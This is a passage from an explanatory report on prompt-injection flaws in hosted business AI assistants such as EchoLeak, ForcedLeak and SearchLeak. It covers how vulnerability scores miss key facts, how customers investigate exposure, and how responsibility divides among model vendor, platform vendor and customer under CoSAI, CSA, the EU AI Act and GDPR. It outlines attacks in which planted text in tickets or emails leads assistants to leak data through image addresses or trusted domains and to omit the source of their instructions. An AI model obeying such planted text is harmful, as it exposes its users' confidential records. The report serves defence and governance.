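The answers can be wrong. The National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak and SearchLeak the same score, 7.5, with the same answer to every question, although SearchLeak needed a click and EchoLeak did not. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a history of SearchLeak's entry on the website CVEFeed, shows that the database's analysts added their score on 8 June, a week before Varonis published its article. Only Microsoft's own score, 6.5, allows for the click. (The Next Web reported that both scores were 6.5, perhaps because the database lists the vendor's score next to its own.)

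Even correct answers leave out much of what a customer needs to know about these flaws:

- **How much the assistant could reach.** The top answer for leaked data is "high". At the fictional company, that could describe an assistant limited to 2,000 unresolved tickets or one that can open 205,000 records. CVSS has optional fields in which customers can adjust a score to their own circumstances, but the public entries leave them undefined.
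- **How often the model falls for it.** EchoLeak's attack complexity is "low" in both assessments. CVSS has no field for an attack success rate, so an injection that works one time in fifty could get the same score as one that always works.
- **Whether the customer built something similar.** The score applies to the vendor's product, and removing a flaw there does not remove it from a customer's own agents.

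It also matters who set the score. A vendor's score in the catalogue is listed with the answers used to calculate it, so anyone can check them. Noma, which found ForcedLeak, seems to have set its score of 9.4. A finder gains attention from a high score, while a vendor might prefer a low one. These incentives do not always determine the score, since Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher than the database did.

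ForcedLeak and SalesBleed seem to have had no CVE number when they became public. The Hacker News' article on ForcedLeak gives a number for EchoLeak but none for ForcedLeak, and Poireault gives none for SalesBleed. Customers who rely on automatic alerts from the CVE catalogue would have received no alert for either flaw.

Another figure, EPSS, estimates the probability that somebody will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 GCVE listed BodySnatcher at 53%, higher than almost 99% of catalogued flaws. A self-hosted customer that has not upgraded should take that seriously. GCVE listed EchoLeak at 7%, but Microsoft had fixed the only copy of that software more than a year earlier, so any attempts to exploit it would fail.

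### What the customer does next

Suppose the fictional company reads on 25 September that its assistant had a flaw like ForcedLeak, which let attackers use planted text to send data out in an image address. The vendor had fixed the flaw on 8 September.

**Was the feature on?** The administrator finds that the company enabled the assistant on 1 March, so it was exposed for 191 days. If the assistant had been off throughout, or unable to read outsiders' text, the company would only have to check its custom agents. A company that never changed a setting may still have been exposed. Aim Security told Copilot customers that the default configuration had very probably left them at risk from EchoLeak. It also mentioned an option to stop Copilot from using external emails, which would have protected customers who had chosen it.

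To reconstruct an attack, the company needs logs of which account made each request, what text the model received and from which record, which tools it called with what inputs, and what it answered. Platforms keep some of this. Workday, for example, records both the agent and the employee, but companies could not have detected the impersonation in BodySnatcher from ServiceNow's conversation logs. For ForcedLeak, Nudge Security advised Agentforce customers to search records of the agents' tool calls and outputs for outside images or links added while an agent was handling a lead. It also suggested looking for queries or emails an agent produced shortly after an employee asked about a particular lead.

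The model's answer may be the least useful part of the log for an investigator. In EchoLeak, according to Goldman, Copilot's answer could leave out the source of its instructions, so an investigator would need a record of which emails Copilot had retrieved. The leak itself can be hard to spot in network logs, because EchoLeak and SearchLeak sent data out through Microsoft's own services, and a browser's visit to Teams or Bing looks ordinary. For SearchLeak, Varonis recommended searching for Copilot links that contained instructions, and The Next Web also suggested looking for unusual requests to Bing's image search.

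Log retention depends on the product, the licence and the customer's settings. If the fictional company keeps its logs for 90 days, the oldest entry on 25 September dates from 27 June, so the company can check only the last 73 of the 191 days, or 38%. BeyondMachines notes that an attack like this can lie dormant until an employee triggers it, so an investigator can't limit the search to the days just after a suspicious ticket arrived. The company should find out its retention periods before it needs the logs, and keeping them for a year would be safer than 90 days. But detailed logs contain copies of confidential records, so they need their own access rules.

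Companies usually keep tickets longer than logs, so the company can still search its tickets for the planted text. At 10,000 tickets from outsiders a year, it received about 5,200 during the exposure. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of honest tickets would raise about 52 false alarms, which one person could read in an afternoon. The company should also check the tickets' edit history, since an assistant that can edit tickets could have removed the planted text after acting on it.

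The administrator should check whether the company's own agents have the same weakness by looking for Willison's three conditions for data theft in every agent the company built or bought elsewhere. A disclosure about another vendor's product is also a reason to check. The head of Aim's research team described ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak. EchoLeak became public 47 days before Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce, so a Salesforce customer had time to ask which outside addresses its agents could contact.

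**Which credentials need replacing?** Colleagues at the fictional company have typed passwords into old tickets. Unless the logs rule out a theft, the company should replace every password in the tickets that the assistant could open, not only those it can prove have leaked. This is tedious, but a stolen password remains useful to an attacker long after the vendor has fixed the flaw. After BodySnatcher, the company would also have to review every account and role added before the fix, because an attacker could have created a new administrator account. SearchLeak could expose login codes that expire within minutes, so evidence of their misuse would be in the login records of other services.

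If the company finds that personal data left its systems, it may have to tell regulators and the people affected, sometimes quickly. The flaw alone is not a data breach. European Union law generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach. The hardest case is when the company's logs have expired and it cannot tell whether data was stolen. It will then need a lawyer's advice on what to disclose, and it should at least record what it searched and what was missing.

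### Demonstrations and real thefts

None of the five flaws in the table has led to a publicly confirmed theft. Microsoft told Fortune that EchoLeak had not affected any customers, and said in its advisory that nobody had exploited SearchLeak. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had exploited BodySnatcher. Salesforce declined to answer when The Register (2025) asked whether anyone had abused ForcedLeak. Poireault's report on SalesBleed mentions no attacks on customers.

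Microsoft is better placed than its customers to find an attack on Copilot because it runs the servers. But its SearchLeak advisory does not explain how it searched for attacks or how far back its records went. CISA found no exploitation of BodySnatcher or EchoLeak, but it assessed them only two and three days, respectively, after their catalogue entries appeared, so its findings could not cover later attacks.

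Incident databases can contain the opposite mistake. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw that "allowed attackers" to steal emails and authentication codes. A reader could easily count that as a theft, although the only known attack was a demonstration by Varonis.

Criminals are nevertheless interested in the technique. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill reported that criminals were developing injection tools. Both reports are evidence of attempts, not of successful thefts, and neither concerns a help desk. But criminals can plant text in a help desk ticket just as easily as on a website.

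In a confirmed theft in August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens, which are credentials that let one program log in to another, to copy data out of many companies' Salesforce systems. Google's threat researchers reported that the tokens belonged to Drift, a Salesloft chat product that many businesses had connected to Salesforce. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. They did not need to deceive Drift's chatbot because they already had its access, so resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped them.

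This makes stolen credentials at least as urgent a concern as planted text for anyone connecting an assistant to a business platform. The fictional company can prepare by listing every connected application that has its own login, what that login can reach, who can revoke it and what would stop working without it. If a vendor then announces a theft on a Friday evening, the person on duty can cut off the application within minutes, without first finding out who owns it.

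## Dividing responsibility among model vendor, platform vendor and customer

Platform vendors publish which security tasks they handle and which they leave to the customer, which partly settles in advance who should have prevented a theft. This arrangement, known as shared responsibility, comes from cloud computing.

A company that runs software on its own computers has to secure all of it. Microsoft explains that when the company moves to the cloud, some of this work passes to the provider, and how much depends on what the company rents. If it rents only computing power, it still has to secure every program it installs. If it rents finished software, as most ServiceNow, Workday and Salesforce customers do, the vendor secures the machines and the program, and the customer mainly looks after accounts, settings and data. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, argues that this division works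 because customers understand their share and have developed the skills to handle it.

Responsibility is harder to divide when a model vendor is involved. The customer usually has a contract with the platform vendor but none with the model vendor, so it has little leverage over the company whose model an attacker manipulated. All three companies can also contribute to the same theft. Suppose the malicious ticket leads to a theft at the fictional company. The model followed the planted text, the platform displayed an image from an outside address, and the customer had let the assistant search 200,000 tickets. Changing any one of these might have prevented the loss, so each company can truthfully say that either of the others might have prevented it.

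The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry coalition CoSAI, covers a similar case, in which a prompt injection gets a chatbot to expose personal data. The model vendor is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud provider is responsible for the isolation that contains the damage, and the application's developer for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and preparing for incidents. This is a sensible way to assign repairs, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the harm.

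### How the frameworks divide the work

Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers. The platform layer contains the model and the machines it runs on. The application layer builds the prompts and connects the model to data and plug-ins. The usage layer covers what people do with the product, along with user training, identity and access, and data governance. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for its security. With a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft runs the two technical layers, and the customer manages how employees use the product and secures the data. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products because they leave customers the least to do. This is good advice, though Microsoft also has a commercial interest in giving it because it sells those products.

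This framework has only two parties, Microsoft and the customer. If a Microsoft product uses another company's model, the customer still deals with Microsoft alone. That is simple for the customer, but it doesn't show what Microsoft can require of the other company. Microsoft's *AI security best practices* mentions a separate responsibility model for agents, which a customer should also read before switching on an agent.

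The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives the model vendor its own role. Its AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of security controls that maps each one to the parties responsible for it. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists five roles, which correspond to the parties at the fictional company roughly as follows:

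| CSA's role | What it does | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | The model vendor |
| Cloud service provider | Runs the underlying infrastructure | The platform vendor or an outside company such as Microsoft |
| Orchestrated service provider | Supplies the layer that integrates and governs models | The platform vendor |
| Application provider | Supplies the application that people use | The platform vendor |
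| AI customer | Uses the application | The customer |

One company can have several roles. ServiceNow has at least two, and it is also the model provider when an assistant runs on one of its own models.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in mid-2026. It includes a dedicated section on model security, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). CSA's *AI Controls Matrix* page explains how vendors can submit a self-assessment to a CSA registry. A customer can ask for that document, though it is the vendor's own evaluation of its work.

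Microsoft's framework is quicker to use for a customer who wants to know what to do next, but CSA's is better for finding tasks that each company assumed another would handle.

CoSAI's main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. This is a good rule, but CoSAI does not always follow it. It treats responsibility for several layers of a finished product as shared and makes two vendors jointly accountable for the most autonomous agents.

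Its treatment of prompts is more useful. CoSAI counts ServiceNow's agents, Salesforce's Einstein and Microsoft Copilot as finished products. For such products, it makes the platform vendor, as the application's developer, accountable for the standing instructions and the documents that the software retrieves, and the customer accountable for what users type. A supplier's ticket could count as user input or as a retrieved document, because the supplier typed it but the platform retrieved it and put it in the prompt. Treating it as a retrieved document makes more sense, since the platform determines how the harness separates it from the instructions.

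The frameworks divide responsibility for autonomous agents differently. CoSAI assigns more accountability to vendors as agents need less human input. The customer is accountable for an assistant when an employee starts each action, but the developer is accountable for an agent's behaviour once it can carry out a plan that an employee has approved. The customer remains accountable for setting limits on agents that act alone. In SoftwareOne's description of Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, Microsoft supplies the controls and logs, while the customer configures them and owns the outcomes of actions that agents take under human authority. SoftwareOne calls this division reasonable but advises customers not to accept it as settled. Employees approve most of agents' requests, so under this division a vendor could shift responsibility for nearly every mistake to the customer by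 adding an approval button.

### Who can operate each control

In practice, ServiceNow's response to the Now Assist disclosure and Salesforce's first response to PipeLeak both left much of the work with customers.

The next table shows who can operate each control and who Microsoft or CoSAI makes responsible for it in a finished product. In CoSAI's tables, the accountable party answers for a task and the responsible party carries it out.

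| Control | Who can operate it | Who is said to be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Model resistance | The model vendor trains the model, and the platform vendor chooses which models to offer | CoSAI: the model vendor. Microsoft: Microsoft, as the product's provider |
| Prompt construction | The platform vendor, although customers can choose some of the fields | CoSAI: the platform vendor, except for what users type |
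| Identity | The platform vendor writes the login checks, and the customer manages accounts | Microsoft: the customer. CoSAI: the customer is accountable and the platform provider responsible |
| Default settings | The platform vendor sets them, and customers can change the ones they know about | CoSAI: the platform vendor for design, the customer for configuration |
| Exits | The platform vendor controls browser policies and its own servers, and the customer controls contacts and connected applications | CoSAI: the platform vendor is accountable for connections and the customer responsible |
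| Permissions | The customer, using the roles and rules that the platform offers | CoSAI: the customer decides what the assistant may access, and the platform vendor builds the controls |
| Monitoring | The platform vendor has the fullest logs, and the customer sees what the vendor makes available | CoSAI: the customer monitors how agents use their tools |

The two columns mostly match on model resistance and prompt construction. The biggest mismatches are in identity, defaults and monitoring, where the customer can be responsible for something it only partly controls. For example, a customer can't review logs the vendor doesn't provide or replace a login check inside the vendor's product.

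The model vendor may see even less. Microsoft says it does not share customers' logs or content with model providers. This protects confidentiality, but it also means an outside model vendor may not learn how attackers deceived its model in a Microsoft product unless someone reports it.

It would be fairer to hold whoever can operate a control responsible for it. If two companies each operate part of a control, they should specify who is responsible for each part instead of calling the whole control shared.

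### Four hard cases

In BodySnatcher, ServiceNow's connections used the same secret at every customer. Customers had not chosen it and could not have made it unique by managing their accounts well. Yet applying the frameworks mechanically would put the flaw under identity and access, and so hold the customer accountable. That category has to be split. Whoever writes a login check should answer for whether it works, and the customer should answer for what each account may do. If a customer built its own connection and that connection accepted an email address as proof of identity, the customer would be responsible for that too.

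Responsibility for the unsafe defaults in Now Assist, which ServiceNow calls intended, is harder to assign because customers could change them. CoSAI's division of responsibility supports both sides because it assigns orchestration to the provider and configuration to the customer. But ServiceNow knew how its three defaults worked together, and most customers probably did not. If 1,000 customers each spent two hours finding and changing the settings, they would spend 2,000 hours undoing a choice that ServiceNow could change once for new installations. The platform vendor should therefore be responsible for a default until it has clearly warned the customer. A customer who then keeps the setting for convenience takes on much of the responsibility.

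The expired domain in ForcedLeak was on Salesforce's own list of trusted addresses, so the platform vendor was responsible and had to take back control of it. But customers can also approve outside addresses. If the fictional company approved a supplier's website and the supplier later let the domain expire, the company would be responsible for fixing the same weakness. Salesforce could not be expected to know which suppliers the company still used, although it could reasonably warn the company when any approved domain was about to expire.

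A platform vendor can replace the model in a product without changing the product's name or settings, and the assistant may then start following instructions an attacker has planted in the text it reads, which it used to ignore. CoSAI expects model vendors to document changes between versions and expects vendors at several layers to test against attacks. It gives customers of finished products no duties concerning the model itself. Vendors cannot test every customer's combination of fields, roles and agents, so some combinations may go untested after an update.

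The platform vendor should carry most of the responsibility for a model change, since it decides when to switch and can delay a model that performs badly. The customer should test its own configuration, but it can do so only if the platform vendor announces the change early enough.

### Who should carry most of the burden?

The disclosed vulnerabilities are a reason to put most of the responsibility on the platform vendor. ServiceNow, Microsoft and Salesforce could each repair a flaw for all their hosted customers at once, and no customer could have closed the Teams route in EchoLeak or the Bing route in SearchLeak. But a platform vendor does not know its customers' business. It cannot tell whether a particular help desk needs old tickets, or which of two suppliers may see a price. If it were held responsible for every bad outcome, it might remove features that careful customers use safely.

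The vendor could avoid much of that problem by shipping the product with narrow access and letting customers widen it. The customer would then supply the knowledge the vendor lacks, and the log would record who made the decision. Some customers would switch everything on without reading the warnings, but they would at least have made that choice themselves.

Others might assign responsibility first to the model vendor, because a model that never obeyed planted text would remove the cause of most of these attacks. There are few model vendors, so an improvement by one can protect thousands of companies. The large differences between models in PromptArmor's tests also suggest that training matters a great deal. But a model vendor does not set permissions or block the routes by which data can leave, and may never see the platform's settings. It would also be odd to make a company guarantee full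 resistance to prompt injection, since nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

A model vendor can still be held responsible for what it controls, including testing honestly and giving notice of changes. OpenAI's published failure rate for hidden instructions is useful evidence about one version, but the next version may do worse. Business customers could also reasonably expect model vendors to give them test results for repeated attacks.

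NHIMG's *Why do AI agents complicate shared-responsibility models?*, from a trade site on software identities, places responsibility on the customer, who chose the agent's job, gave it permissions and benefits from its work. The provider can secure the platform, but it does not make the business decision to let an agent read mail or trigger a payment. This argument is convincing when the customer has built the agent or given it a broad service account, but much less so when the customer can't inspect the relevant part of the product.

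A customer who cannot judge a product can leave it off, but only if it is off by default. ServiceNow's ticket summaries are on by default for new customers. Leaving an assistant off also becomes harder as vendors build more of their products around it.

On balance, the platform vendor should bear most of the responsibility for a hosted assistant, because it chooses the model and controls most of the items in the table. The customer's share grows as it adds its own agents, connections and permissions. For example, a company that builds an agent and gives it access to every personnel file can't hold the platform vendor responsible for that choice.

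### When an HR assistant falls under EU employment rules

CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to the law and to contracts. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers, which supply AI systems under their own names, and to deployers, which use them at work. For a standard HR assistant, the platform vendor is normally the provider and the customer is the deployer.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including many that help recruit or manage people. The provider has to manage the system's risks, document it and make it resistant to manipulation. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and inform workers before using it on them. It also has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, so the 90 days of logs in the earlier example would not be enough.

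These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then will fall under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A new model or set of tools might count as such a change, so a customer should ask the vendor how it will decide. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Providers and deployers of any AI system already have a lighter duty to support the AI literacy of staff who work with it, though they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

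The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) expects the final version by the end of 2026. The draft leads to the following results for an HR assistant:

| What the assistant does | Likely classification |
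|---|---|
| Ranks applicants or scores their answers | High-risk |
| Decides leave requests, or heavily influences the decision | High-risk |
| Evaluates training that affects promotion | High-risk |
| Answers new employees' questions about company policies | Not high-risk, unless it also monitors them or affects their terms of work |
| Schedules interviews or acknowledges applications | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
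| Reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract is ending, without suggesting a decision | Not high-risk |

A provider that claims an exemption must still document its assessment and register the system, according to Secure Privacy. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system can be high-risk even if a manager makes the formal decision, provided that the system's output heavily influences the result. The European Commission also treats linked agents as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent summarises a leave request, another compares it with the rota and a third drafts the refusal, the company can't classify each as a harmless clerical tool.

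An ordinary IT help desk mostly falls outside these rules. Sorting tickets by product, for example, is not a decision about a worker. But assigning tickets to technicians based on their past speed is probably covered, because McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* lists the allocation of tasks based on individual behaviour among the covered uses. Using the ticket history to evaluate those technicians would also be covered.

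A system's legal risk category is a poor measure of its security risk. An agent that only enters pay rises managers have already decided may well fall outside the high-risk rules, since it makes no decisions about people. But if it can write to the pay database, deceiving it could do far more damage than deceiving an assistant that ranks ten applicants.

### When the customer takes on the provider's duties

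Under the Act, a customer that sells nothing can still become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the fictional company takes a general agent builder, which the platform vendor offers for IT work, and uses it to make an agent that ranks job applicants. The company would probably take on the provider's duties for that agent, including documentation and testing.

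The original provider then has to cooperate, for example by explaining known failures and giving access for testing. But the amended Act removes this duty if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company could therefore lose the vendor's help because of an instruction its HR staff had not read.

According to the European Commission, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's marketing promotes them. For example, a vendor that advertises its agent builder with a picture of ranked job applicants would have difficulty arguing that the customer alone chose to use it for recruitment.

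The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model or tool for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Under the 2026 amendments, a breach of this rule can lead to a fine. For large companies, the Act sets the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule gives platform vendors a strong reason to obtain notice of model changes, although the Act does not specifically mention such notice. The customer is not normally a party to the agreement, so it should ask the platform vendor what the agreement covers.

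### Who answers for personnel data

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to personnel files, regardless of the AI Act's rules for the assistant that reads them. The employer decides why and how to use the personal data in these files, which makes it the controller. The platform vendor normally handles the data on the employer's behalf, which makes it a processor. If the platform sends parts of the files to an outside model vendor, that vendor is usually another processor, and the platform vendor needs the employer's authorisation to use it.

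The employer must choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees and have a contract with them. It may also need to carry out a data protection impact assessment before switching the assistant on. Both controller and processor must provide security that suits the risk. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay, and the controller handles any notice to the regulator and the people affected.

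The GDPR partly makes up for the lack of a contract between customer and model vendor. If the model vendor fails in its data protection duties as a further processor, the platform vendor remains fully liable to the employer for that failure. An employee who suffers harm can claim full compensation from any controller or processor that is partly responsible, and the company that pays can recover the others' shares from them.

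A flaw in a vendor's product does not automatically excuse the employer. If a flaw like EchoLeak exposed personnel files, the regulator could still ask why a help-desk assistant had access to all 5,000 of them. The employer would have a better answer if it had limited the assistant to the files it needed.

Data protection can also make an investigation harder. Under agreements like Salesforce's, outside model vendors retain no data. This leaves fewer places from which somebody could steal a personnel file, but the model vendor has no copy of the prompt used to manipulate its model, so the platform vendor or the customer has to keep that evidence.

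### What to settle in the contract

Contracts for business software often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. Suppose the fictional company pays $400,000 a year for its platform, and a breach of all 5,000 personnel files costs it $400 per file, or $2 million. Under such a limit, the company would bear $1.6 million of that even if the vendor were entirely to blame. The limit applies between the two companies and does not stop an employee from claiming compensation under the GDPR. Some contracts set a higher limit for data breaches, which is worth negotiating for a platform that holds so many personnel files.

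Outsiders will usually complain to the company they dealt with. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. Whether the airline could recover the money from its software supplier was a separate matter.

Platform vendors often write their terms to make customers responsible for what they build. Microsoft's *Transparency note* for its agent-building service, for example, makes customers responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with the law. A customer is unlikely to get such a term changed, but can ask the vendor for the information needed to comply with it. CoSAI suggests requesting the results of adversarial tests, a summary of penetration tests, response times for incidents and documentation on how to override an agent.

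The four hard cases suggest more specific requests. The fictional company could ask for 30 days' notice before the vendor replaces a model, with the option to keep the old one during that time. It could also ask the vendor to announce any change to a security default, confirm that customers don't share secrets, and regularly check who owns the domains on its trusted lists. It should ask how long the vendor keeps prompts and tool calls, and how quickly it will hand them over after an attack. A large customer may get these terms into the contract. A smaller one may get only an email from the sales team, but that is still useful before deciding which records the assistant may open.
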